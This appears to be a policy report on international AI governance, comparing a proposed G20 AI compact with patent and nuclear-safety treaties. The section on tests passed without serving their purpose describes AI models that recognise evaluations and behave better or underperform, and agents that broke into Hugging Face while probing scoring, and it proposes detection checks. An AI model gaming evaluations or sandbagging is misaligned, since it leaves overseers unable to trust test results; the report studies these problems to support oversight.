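The clause on safety standards leaves their content to each country, so a promise of strict compliance covers very little in a country that has no standards. Britain, for example, currently has no law on frontier models. The words "or recognized" may be useful because a country such as Sierra Leone could recognize the EU's rules instead of writing its own, and could later withdraw that recognition.

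The promise on shutdown mechanisms is the closest the declaration comes to a common safety requirement. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, but only to models within the developer's control. This excludes copies of downloadable weights, even though these are where one country's decision affects others most. Developers separately "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, which means altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not promise to do anything about it, and they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

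### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a summit in Miami in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), so there is less than a year to negotiate the compact.

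The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

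The second and third are mostly procedural and overlap with the Paris Declaration. The other two are more substantive, because a government could not guarantee either without restricting some models. The fourth could also conflict with open-weight releases, which many countries rely on for cheap access.

Burnham presented the list as the start of a conversation. He told members of Parliament that the independent experts could be embedded in AI companies (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. For now, the compact is a proposal that Burnham is asking other governments to support (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

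Observers doubt that Britain can do this without the two largest AI powers. Krasodomski, of the think tank Chatham House, argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation, but Brown was responding to the 2008 crash, and leaders in 2027 may have no such disaster to respond to.

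Britain also lacks some of the powers it wants other countries to adopt. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law. The government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This lets Britain fit its law to whatever the G20 agrees, but it also means Britain cannot show other governments a working example. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

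A compact on reports, tests and incident notices seems possible, though perhaps only a loosely worded one. A compact that limits what developers may build seems very unlikely by November 2027, because the G20 works by consensus and either the United States or China could block it.

### Where the major powers stand

The United States objects mainly to new institutions. Before a G20 meeting in September 2026, a White House official announced that the US would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signaled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

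The US government does want access to models for itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) describes an executive order, signed on 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. A separate federal center has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. American officials could therefore supply much of what a common report needs, but these arrangements do not oblige them to share it with anyone abroad.

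China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026. Its tentative headquarters is in Shanghai. A Chinese state research academy also invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings dialogue thought the new organization was more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Those participants spoke anonymously at a forum run by Western think tanks, so a Chinese account would probably be more favorable.

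The EU already requires developers to report, and it needs a new body less than the others do. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, its representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. A common reporting form based on the EU's own would suit the EU well, which is one reason the United States might refuse it.

All three accept that someone should test frontier models, but they disagree about whether developers should have to cooperate and who should see the results. Relations between the United States and China are mixed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the presidents' meeting in May with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. But in November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains,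 which *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's official Science and Technology Daily, attacked. Some of the Brookings participants thought that the UN would achieve little unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. Responding to such an incident would be a good subject for a first procedural agreement, because neither country can contain one alone.

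### A club or a universal body

The choice between a small club and a universal body is part of an older argument about whether AI governance should have one center or many. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew lessons from the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They found that a central body carries more political weight and is easier for small countries to take part in, since they cannot staff a dozen forums. But it is slow to set up and hard to change, and it often has to choose between many members and demanding rules. They concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

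Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that rival regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards, and that new global mechanisms could be hollow.

Procedural harmonization makes broad membership easier, but sharing confidential results makes it harder because each additional recipient increases the risk that a dangerous transcript will leak.

A club would struggle without the countries where developers work. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. A club without either country would host about a tenth of that computing power. Its members could still demand reports on models sold in their markets, as the EU does, but they would have little influence over a model used only inside an American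 or Chinese company.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June for a coalition led by the United States. Such a coalition would cover most frontier developers from the start but probably make China less willing to join later. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) favors more cooperation among middle powers, with British help. These countries could start sooner but would have much less to report on.

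Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that any of these groups has enough reason to act before a crisis. The United States can regulate its own developers without foreign help, and middle powers do not want to lose access to American models. Leicht also points out that successful agreements on civil technology have generally avoided sharing security-relevant information. This is a serious problem for the patent comparison, because patent offices share applications that will be published after 18 months, whereas under an AI agreement governments would be asked to share secrets they want to keep.

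The best arrangement would probably be a club with published conditions for joining and two levels of access. Any country could use the common forms, read the public findings and receive urgent warnings. Only members that met security rules and let others inspect their institutes would receive full test records. The Patent Cooperation Treaty is similar in that all members belong on equal terms but only some offices do the searches. The conditions should be the same for every country, with no invitation required, or China would have good grounds for calling the body an exclusive Western club.

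### Legal form and the common office

States can sign a declaration quickly, and one is enough for agreeing on report headings or test protocols. The Common Criteria arrangement on IT security has worked for decades without being a treaty. But some commitments need the force of law. An official who receives a developer's secrets must be able to keep them confidential, and a regulator may need legal authority to send an incident notice abroad. Governments also find it easier to stop paying for a body when they have no legal duty to fund it.

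The drawback of a treaty is that it takes time. The first applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) were filed eight years after it was signed. Governments could begin with a non-binding arrangement for forms and public findings, and those that were ready could later sign a treaty on exchanging confidential information.

They should draft that treaty before they need it. Chatham House (2026) argues that durable international regimes more often result from a systemic failure than from foresight, and gives the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 as an example. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later, partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on reportable events in 1985. They did not adopt a convention on nuclear safety until 1994. After a serious AI accident, governments might likewise agree to report accidents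 long before they agreed on standards, and Leicht recommends preparing narrow proposals for such moments.

The common office could be modeled on WIPO, which handles applications under the PCT but does not grant or refuse patents. An AI office would maintain the forms, forward incident notices, run the public repository and keep a register of recognized evaluators. Like the national authorities that license evaluators, it should not test models itself.

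Washington opposes new bodies, so using an existing one would be easier. The Network already works on test methods, and the OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, but China belongs to neither. Governments could start at one of them and let non-members take part in the technical committees, provided they later moved the office somewhere more neutral if China wanted to join.

Voting rules could also attract large countries. PCT members have one vote each, but they can change certain rules only if no country whose office acts as a searching authority objects. An AI agreement could give the countries that run shared evaluations a similar veto over test protocols, but not over deadlines for incident notices.

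### Who pays

WIPO is unusual among UN agencies because its users pay for most of it. Roughly three-quarters of its income comes from PCT fees and less than 5 percent from member governments. In 2025 the basic international filing fee was 1,330 Swiss francs. At that rate, the year's 275,900 applications would bring in about 367 million francs, not counting extra charges for long applications or discounts for online filing and poorer applicants. Searching authorities charge a separate fee.

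This income protects WIPO from governments that withhold money to get their way. The World Health Organization has no such protection, and it lost what had long been its largest government funder when the United States left in January 2026. The income also lets WIPO pay for training in countries that file very few patents.

But WIPO earns more when more people file, whether or not their inventions deserve patents and whether or not national offices use the shared search. If inventors went back to filing directly abroad, WIPO would lose most of its income, so it has little financial reason to favor a simpler system like the one Thomas proposes. Members also argue about how to spend the money. In 2015 the United States objected to using patent fees to support a separate, loss-making system for place names such as Champagne.

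The same fee model would not work well for AI because too few developers would be paying. Suppose the common office cost $40 million a year and received 50 full reports. The fee would be $800,000 per report, and developers could save money by filing fewer updates. If the developers had a combined revenue of $200 billion, a 0.02 percent levy on it would raise the same amount without charging for each report.

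| Source of money | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per report | Users pay | Developers report less, or the office encourages needless reports |
| Levy on large developers | Steady income at a small cost to each | The office depends on a few companies |
| Contributions from governments | Independence from industry | A large member withholds its share |
| One host government | Quick to start | The host gains too much influence |

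The levy is the best of these if national governments collect it and pass it on, because the office would never have to negotiate with a company it might need to embarrass. Government contributions could cover perhaps half the budget, so no single company or country could close the office by refusing to pay. Incident notices should always be free.

### What a country without frontier developers would gain

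Most countries will never receive a report from a domestic developer. Similarly, residents of low-income countries file almost no international patent applications, yet their patent offices can use the searches that others have done on foreign inventions. An AI agreement would let a regulator in Freetown, for example, read a full evaluation of a model that Sierra Leone's banks were about to adopt, without needing the computers or specialists to run one.

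Early warnings might be worth more than the evaluations. If AI agents escaped from a company in California and began attacking payment systems, a small country that was warned could disconnect some of its own systems before the attack reached them. Members could also ask for tests in local languages, where safeguards may be weaker, and use the common form instead of designing their own.

Many of these countries want capacity-building first. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to put it at the top of their list, while most other groups chose safety. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and that offer may attract more members than a well-designed form would. Training would be more convincing if it included running tests. Kenya's institute has not yet run any in the Network's joint exercises.

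To join, a government would need secure computers, a confidentiality law and a few officials who understood the reports. It might also worry about offending the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, some countries in an American-led technology partnership were already seeking reassurance in July about their access to US models, after the US government held up the release of one.

Countries that stayed out could still read the public reports, so they would have less reason to join. The PLT has the same weakness. The agreement could give only members full test records, the right to request new tests, and a vote, but it should share urgent warnings with every country. Attackers can use an unprotected country's computers to reach everyone else's, so members would benefit from warning non-members.

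## How a procedural regime fails and how to notice

Treaties on climate, nuclear power and patents have all had trouble turning well-run procedures into results. Their history and recent findings about how AI models behave in tests suggest five ways an AI agreement could fail, all of which a reviewer could detect early.

### Reports that change no decision

A safety report makes a difference only if someone reads it, notices a problem and has both the power and a reason to act. An agreement that has strict rules for filing reports but none for what happens afterward can fail at any of these steps and still have an excellent filing record.

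The Paris Agreement on climate lets each country choose its own emissions target but sets strict rules for regular progress reports, with some leeway for the poorest countries and small island states. The United States wanted countries to set their own targets and the EU wanted binding ones, so New Zealand suggested a compromise of voluntary targets with strong common reporting. South Africa objected that transparency could not replace legal force.

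Expert reviewers check whether a country's report is complete and how far the country has moved toward its target, but they may not judge whether the target is good enough. Countries also choose their own baseline year, so even complete reports are hard to compare. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 120 in 2005, and promises to emit no more than 84. It can describe that promise as a 16 percent cut from 1990 or a 30 percent cut from 2005. AI developers that choose their own thresholds could cause similar confusion.

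UN projections of warming this century fell from between 3 and 3.5°C in 2015, when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, to 2.8°C under the policies in place in 2025. Cheaper solar power explains some of the fall, and nobody knows how much is due to reporting. *Beyond Pledge and Review* calls peer pressure unlikely to produce enough ambition, but cites research suggesting that preparing a pledge stimulates national policy-making. Reporting can also build expertise. IIED's *Meeting expectations on transparency and more* describes how Malawi and Mauritania used their reporting duties to strengthen national institutions.

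The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, relies even more heavily on reports. Its 98 parties describe their safety measures, question one another in writing and meet to discuss the answers. The convention sets general principles and has no penalties. By the meeting in April 2026, the parties had answered nearly 99 percent of the 5,481 written questions, according to their *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen parties filed no report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant. Another eleven filed late, including China, which has dozens of reactors.

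These figures measure participation and give little indication of whether any reactor became safer. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by the US Congress's audit office, surveyed the 64 parties and received answers from 32. Half of the respondents said the lack of performance measures limited the convention's usefulness.

GAO also found some real effects. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said the convention had helped persuade their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. After questions from other parties, the United States agreed to discuss the costs and benefits of stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. These are officials' accounts, and the United States agreed only to discuss stricter limits, not to adopt them, but the examples show that a report can influence a government that has no duty to act on it.

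For AI, the most useful sign would be the share of serious findings that led a developer or government to change something within six months. A low share would not always mean failure, because developers may fix problems before they file a report. US regulators told GAO that nuclear operators think harder about even routine procedures because foreign experts will read about them. Developers should therefore state in the common report what they changed while preparing it.

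The remedy is to require governments, as well as developers, to respond. Each government would publish a short reply to every serious finding, saying what it would do, if anything, and why. If ten of a year's 50 reports contained a serious finding, twelve governments would write 120 replies, compared with 600, most of them pointless, if they had to answer every report. Officials might still use stock phrases, but a minister who had signed "no action" would have to defend that decision after an accident.

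### A completed procedure mistaken for safety

In 2010 Japan told the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it had "ensured implementation" of the treaty. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) concludes that Japan had apparently not met the convention's standards for licensing, rulemaking and oversight, particularly those on independent regulation and safe siting. Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

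The parties had been confident that their reviews exposed such weaknesses. In GAO's survey, 30 of the 32 respondents rated peer review as very or somewhat effective at encouraging countries to describe and acknowledge their problems, and the other two did not know. A reviewer of an AI agreement should therefore give little weight to members' satisfaction with it.

This mistake is tempting because everyone involved can benefit from it. A developer can advertise that a government institute tested its model, a minister can reassure voters, and a customer can skip its own checks. Nobody has to lie. After the 2026 nuclear review, Lithuania's regulator announced in VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants agreed the country was "properly fulfilling its obligations". That is a statement about treaty duties, but a casual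 reader could easily take it as a verdict on safety. (Little depends on it in this case, since Lithuania shut its last power reactor in 2009.)

An AI agreement could require the first page of every report to list the risks that nobody tested and to state that filing is not approval. It could also forbid developers from calling a model "approved" because they filed a report on it. These rules are easy to follow, but readers soon learn to ignore standard warnings, so the list of untested risks should be specific to the model.

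Inspectors could choose one in five reports at random and compare them with the developers' internal records. The share with an important error or omission would indicate how far to trust the rest. This would require skilled staff from outside the institute that ran the original tests, and access that developers may resist giving.

A lack of criticism is another warning sign. The 2026 nuclear review identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions, and 229 good practices and areas of good performance, so about half of its findings called for further work. If two years of AI reports contained almost no criticism, they would most likely be leaving problems out.

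Fukushima is also the best argument for having such a regime. The parties already had a forum and a set of reports to improve. AFP's *Post-Fukushima meeting calls for more work on nuclear safety* (2012) reported that by August 2012 they had revised their procedures and guidance to make reviews more rigorous. The IAEA also lists an international action plan, stress tests of European plants and revised safety standards among the responses. Governments could have done some of this without the convention, but they would first have had to agree on whom to talk to and what to ask.

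### Passing the test without serving its purpose

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

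AI models can do something similar without anyone programming them to. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts, found that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behavior accordingly, and that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. Researchers have since seen models reason during training about how their answers would shape future models, and METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation was scored.

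A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may hide a dangerous ability by performing worse than it can. To illustrate the first effect, suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10 percent of tasks when it does not recognize a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it recognizes 40 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 10), or 6.4 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 90 percent of tests, they will measure (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10), or 1.9 percent. The newer model appears more than three times as safe, but in real use both take the forbidden action 10 percent of the time.

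Procedural harmonization could make it easier for models to detect safety tests and for developers to prepare for them. If ten governments use the same test, there is only one to learn, and a detailed public protocol makes it easier to recognize. Features such as fixed instructions and a familiar setting help governments compare results, but they also give models clues that they are being tested.

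Evaluators can look for comments such as "this is probably a test" in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. A better check is to run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of testing and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves differently, its score depends partly on recognizing the test. Matching behavior is less informative because the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

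The strongest check, as with diesel cars, is to compare test results with behavior in ordinary use. Developers could search samples of real conversations and agents' activity logs for the behavior the tests measure, and report how often it occurs in each setting. This raises privacy problems, and it works only for models that run on computers the developer can monitor. It also comes too late for a danger that must never occur.

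Governments should therefore keep some of their shared tests secret and change them often. If a quarter of the tests were new each time, a model that did well on the familiar ones and badly on the new ones would stand out. Results would be harder to repeat and compare, and good tests are expensive to write, but these drawbacks are reasonable because comparable scores are of little use if they are misleading.

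### One power's standards carried abroad

Large patent offices often repeat one another's searches, but small ones may rely too much on foreign work. For *Trust me* (2007), Drahos visited patent offices in Southeast Asia and asked examiners which foreign offices they trusted. In Vietnam, an examiner with a patent application for a medicine first checked what the EPO had decided, and might then look at the American and Japanese results.

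The Laotian patent office had four people, who were waiting for computers, and until shortly before Drahos's visit every five Indonesian examiners had shared one computer. The EPO had enormous databases and had spent years training examiners from poorer countries. Drahos calls the result "technocratic trust", meaning confidence in a system's technical output, and warns of a "creeping lock-in" as offices adopt the EPO's software, then its searches and finally its decisions. In a later book covering 45 countries, Drahos argues that the European, American and Japanese offices built this trust deliberately, and that the resulting network serves multinational companies.

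Parwani, Perehudoff and de Ruijter (2025), in *Trust Beyond Borders*, count thirteen formal partnerships in which another patent office should normally reuse the European Patent Office's (EPO) searches, opinions and final decisions, as far as its own law allows. Six countries outside the European system let applicants extend a European patent to their territory without a new substantive examination. The EPO's 2023 plan refers to "exporting converged European quality standards".

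This can do harm in the case of medicines, because companies often seek secondary patents on new forms or uses of a known drug, and these can delay cheaper copies. India refuses patents on new forms of a known substance unless the new form is more effective, while the EPO is more permissive. World Trade Organization rules exempt the least developed countries from granting patents on medicines until 2034, or until they leave that group. Cambodia's agreement with the EPO preserves the exemption, but Parwani and colleagues found no similar clause in the agreement with Laos, which was due to leave the group in late 2026.

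De Rassenfosse and colleagues found the EPO stricter overall than most large offices, so the complaint is that its standard for medicines may be too low for a poor country's needs. The evidence from interviews and agreements is also much stronger on how influence spreads than on how many unwanted patents resulted. Parwani and colleagues acknowledge benefits, including faster decisions, less duplicated work and better-trained staff.

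In a shared AI evaluation, the lead country would choose which dangers to look for. A British team might concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a country that relied on its work worried more about election fraud or whether safeguards worked in its own languages. Over time, officials there might follow Britain's decisions without asking whether a model was safe enough for their own country.

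To reduce this risk, governments could share test results but make their own decisions, as they do for chemicals. Each government that relies on another's tests would explain, even if only in a page, why it accepted or refused a model. A reviewer could then count how many governments mentioned a local condition and how many merely repeated the lead institute's conclusion. Matching decisions alone would be weak evidence of copying, since two governments may sensibly reach the same answer.

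A European procedure for assessing medicines intended for use outside the EU suggests another remedy. The World Health Organization and regulators from the countries that will use the medicine take part in the assessment, and the regulators receive training. Parwani and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency issued ten favorable opinions on new medicines through this procedure from 2004 to 2019. Six of the medicines later received 138 approvals in 90 countries, although the data do not show how many of these approvals depended on the European opinion. AI institutes could invite countries that rely on their results to add tasks and watch the tests. That would slow the work. Some countries also have nobody to send, so members would have to pay for training and perhaps temporary staff.

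### Rules that stay still while the technology moves

The Paris Convention's twelve-month priority period for patents dates from 1900. Governments revised the convention, signed in 1883, six times up to 1967, but the next attempt failed. Developing countries wanted more freedom to license patented inventions to local manufacturers when the owners did not use them locally, and industrialized countries resisted. Earlier revisions had required unanimity, and delegates spent much of the first session in 1980 arguing about whether this one should. The conference ended in 1984 without an agreement. Thomas writes that the convention has resisted reform for decades.

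Patent law changed anyway. Industrialized countries took their own proposals to trade negotiations, where they could offer market access, and obtained the World Trade Organization's patent rules. Blocking a revision can therefore shift negotiations to a forum where the weaker side has less influence. If an AI agreement could not be updated, the United States or China might bypass it by writing new terms into its contracts for chips or models.

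The nuclear convention has a different obstacle, which is that an amendment needs a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Switzerland proposed one in December 2013, and it failed in February 2015 after the United States and others objected. Hibbs notes that even a successful vote may achieve little for years. Parties to a separate convention on protecting nuclear material adopted an amendment in 2005 that took effect only in 2016. In AI, eleven years would span the time from the first chatbots that could hold a conversation to models far more capable than today's.

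Detailed rules are easier to update than a treaty, but the updates can move a procedural regime toward substance. Members of the Patent Cooperation Treaty have amended its regulations to add a written opinion to every search report, include every member country in each application automatically, and create the supplementary search. No national parliament had to ratify these changes. An opinion on whether an invention deserves a patent is closer to substance than a search report's list of documents, and some developing countries objected that further proposals would harmonize how national offices examine applications.

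An AI agreement should allow details to change quickly but national powers to change only slowly. Under maritime safety law, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object, and a version of this method would suit AI.

| Rules | Who can change them | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| National control over risk thresholds; protection of secrets | Two-thirds of members | After ratification |
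| Coverage trigger, incident classes and deadlines | Three-quarters of votes cast | After 90 days, unless a third of members object |
| Test questions and grading | Technical committee | After 14 days, with a public record of what changed |

Any veto for countries that run shared evaluations should expire after 60 days unless the vetoing country offers an alternative test. Otherwise a government could protect its own developers by keeping an easy test in use. Small countries would struggle to follow frequent amendments, so the common office should explain each one in plain language and group minor changes together. Developers would also lose some certainty, although they change their own models much more often than these amendments would occur.

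Outdated rules have two measurable effects. Leading models score close to 100 percent on the common tests, so the tests can no longer distinguish between them, and serious incidents increasingly involve models below the compute threshold for coverage. The second effect is especially important because a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

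### A checklist for the first two years

Compliance scores are easy to produce and misread. In *Transparency adherence indices*, Weikmans describes indices of how well countries follow climate reporting rules and asks whether transparency shapes political developments or merely follows them. A good checklist therefore has to measure the effects of reporting as well as whether countries file their reports.

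Two reviewers from outside the common office should score an AI agreement separately and publish their disagreements, because a shared checklist may not make reviewers consistent. The nuclear convention's parties introduced checklists to help their review groups identify good practices consistently, yet in 2026 the groups still used different methods and reached different results.

Each sign scores 1 if it reaches its warning level and 0 if it does not. Missing data should also score 1, or members could improve their results by measuring less. Reviewers should not add the scores together, because excellent filing does not make up for misleading tests. They should publish the counts behind every percentage, since one case could change the percentage substantially when there are only twenty serious findings. The warning levels are suggestions for negotiators to debate and do not come from any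 treaty or study.

| Failure | Sign | Suggested warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Reports change no decision | Serious findings that led to a recorded change within six months | Fewer than 25% |
| Reports change no decision | Serious findings that a member government left unanswered | More than 10% |
| Procedure mistaken for safety | Inspected reports with an important error or omission | More than 10% |
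| Procedure mistaken for safety | Claims that filing means approval, still uncorrected after 30 days | Any by a government, or more than three by developers |
| Test passed, purpose missed | Rate of forbidden actions in monitored use, compared with tests | At least twice as high |
| Test passed, purpose missed | Change in that rate when evaluators remove signs of testing | More than 5 percentage points |
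| Standards carried abroad | Decisions by relying governments that give a local reason | Fewer than 50% |
| Standards carried abroad | Shared evaluations led by the two busiest institutes | More than 70% |
| Rules stay still | Common tests on which the leading models score above 90% | More than a third |
| Rules stay still | Serious incidents involving models below the coverage trigger | More than 20% |
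| Rules stay still | Typical time from proposing a technical change to its taking effect | More than six months |

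## Whether and when to negotiate common thresholds

Governments that share reports and tests could then negotiate a common limit on risk or decide that sharing is enough. Patent law offers evidence on both choices. Countries tried to add common standards to their common patent procedures between 2001 and 2006 and failed, but groups of countries have agreed on patent standards at other times and under other conditions.

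### Six years of talks about a patent standard

In November 2000, five months after countries adopted the PLT, WIPO's patent committee decided to start work on a Substantive Patent Law Treaty (SPLT). It planned to begin with matters that directly affect whether an office grants a patent, such as novelty, inventive step (whether the invention would have been obvious) and how fully an application must describe the invention. According to WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty*, the committee considered a first draft in May 2001 and in November of that year agreed on how the new treaty would fit with the PLT and the PCT.

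The draft then grew to cover what countries could exclude from patents and on what grounds an office could refuse a patent, and some delegations feared losing freedom that existing treaties had left them. Delegations also disagreed about whether applicants should have to disclose the origin of genetic resources, the issue Colombia had raised in 1999.

In 2004 the United States, Japan and the EPO proposed limiting the talks to four issues, the definition of prior art, the grace period, novelty and inventive step. According to WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* (2006), supporters expected better patents, lower costs, less duplicated work and easier access for individual inventors and small companies. In February 2005 a consultation in Casablanca, led by WIPO's director general, produced a similar plan. The patent committee would keep the four issues, and a different committee would deal with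 genetic resources and the adequacy of disclosure.

The Friends of Development, a group of 14 countries that included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, strongly opposed the plan that June. They wanted to negotiate the whole draft as a package, with provisions on technology transfer, anticompetitive practices and governments' freedom to act in the public interest. If the four issues had been negotiated first, these countries would have had little left to bargain with when their own concerns came up. *Agreement Out Of Reach In WIPO Patent Harmonisation Talks* (New, 2005) reports that the US delegation called the full package "unmanageable, inefficient and unworkable". Developing countries also complained that the Casablanca meeting had been by invitation only. Delegates argued about whether the summary of their own meeting could use the word "consensus".

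WIPO's members tried again in 2006, with a three-day open forum in March and a meeting in April to agree on a work program. One side still wanted to discuss four issues, while the other now listed nine, according to WIPO's *Report on the Progress of the Standing Committee* (2006), including exceptions to patent rights and alternative ways to promote innovation. Proposals to group the issues or discuss them on parallel tracks did not resolve the disagreement, and the chair, Ron Marchant of the UK Patent Office, concluded that "It is not yet the time."

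The committee cautiously reopened discussions in 2008 and commissioned studies, but the treaty has stayed on hold. *Breakdown In WIPO Patent Committee Could Symbolise Deeper Differences* (Mara, 2010) describes how members failed in January 2010 to agree on a list of topics for future work, or on whether a study should ask how patents "support" technology transfer or how they "impede" it. One of the nine issues, disclosure of origin, became a separate treaty in 2024. The United States took the four issues to talks among developed countries, but those talks have not produced a treaty either. Europe still has no general grace period, while the United States has one of twelve months, so conflict between rich and poor countries was not the only obstacle.

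Common procedure gave officials a reason to want common standards. A spokeswoman for the US patent office said that agreement on prior art would let countries rely more on one another's examinations. But common procedure did not change which countries stood to gain from common standards, and it gave opponents an argument for going no further. When developed countries suggested in 2010 that the committee might discuss "work sharing", other delegations replied that the term was unclear and that the PCT already covered most of it.

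### The case for waiting

Reichman and Dreyfuss (2007) argued in *Harmonization Without Consensus* that the SPLT came too early for both poor and rich countries. Poor countries were still absorbing the costs of TRIPS, the 1994 agreement that set the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and other intellectual property. TRIPS had, for example, required India to allow patents on medicines that its generic drug makers had been free to copy. Developing countries had at least received trade concessions in return for TRIPS, but a treaty that dealt only with patents could not offer any.

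A single standard for inventive step would also suit few countries, because the right level depends on what a country's inventors can achieve. An easy standard rewards small local improvements but leaves less technology free for competitors to use. Reichman and Dreyfuss disagreed about whether an easy or a strict standard was better for developing countries, and took their disagreement as a reason to let countries try both.

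Reichman and Dreyfuss's argument about rich countries is more relevant to AI. Patent law had developed around the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, and experts disagreed about whether it helped or hurt software and biotechnology. The United States and Europe differed in how they handled both fields. If a treaty fixed one approach, correcting a mistake would require a new international negotiation, and no international body had the authority and expertise to keep the rules up to date. Reichman and Dreyfuss preferred to let countries experiment and then copy whatever worked.

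Some of this copying has happened. In 2007 the United States was the only country that gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to file. It switched in 2013, though no treaty required it to. Japan and South Korea have extended their grace periods from six months to twelve. These changes took years, however, and a longer delay would not have endangered anyone.

The treaty's supporters had a good argument about efficiency. The PCT's shared search has replaced little national work, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues traced about two-thirds of conflicting patent decisions to differences in standards. Even Reichman and Dreyfuss accept that modest harmonization of standards could greatly reduce applicants' costs and make it feasible for offices to share work. Supporters also expected legal certainty to bring investment and technology to poorer countries, but there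 was little evidence about which patent rules would do that. Most of the predictable savings would have gone to frequent applicants and busy patent offices, and there were few of these in the countries that worried about losing the freedom to set their own rules.

### Where countries did agree on substance

Western Europe is the best example of procedural agreement leading to substantive agreement. Members of the Council of Europe agreed on filing formalities in 1953 and on a system for classifying patents in 1954. In the Strasbourg Convention of 1963, they agreed that a patentable invention must be new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. That convention did not take effect until 1980, but by then the European Patent Convention of 1973 had adopted much the same conditions and created the European Patent Office to apply them.

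These countries had similar economies and were building closer trade ties, so they might have agreed on substance without the earlier treaties. They also benefited from agreeing, since one examination could lead to patents in several countries. They kept control over infringement, and their courts sometimes disagreed. In one well-known dispute, a German court found that a hair-removal device infringed a European patent, and a British court found that it did not.

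TRIPS covered a far more varied group of countries. Its members must offer patents of at least 20 years in nearly every field of technology, but may set their own standard for inventive step. Governments negotiated it between 1986 and 1994 as part of a larger trade deal, which developing countries hoped would open markets to their textiles and farm products. A country that breaks the rules can face trade sanctions. In 1997 India lost a case over its treatment of drug patents, and it changed its law in 1999.

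TRIPS was a poor standard for some countries even though governments had agreed to it. Reichman and Dreyfuss say its mistaken assumptions about countries' technological self-sufficiency contributed to a health crisis, because countries that could not make medicines had trouble importing cheap copies. Governments recognized the problem in 2001 and agreed on a waiver in 2003, but the permanent amendment did not take effect until 2017.

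| | European conventions | TRIPS | SPLT | AI thresholds in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Similar economies | Very different economies | Very different economies | Very different, with most leading developers in two countries |
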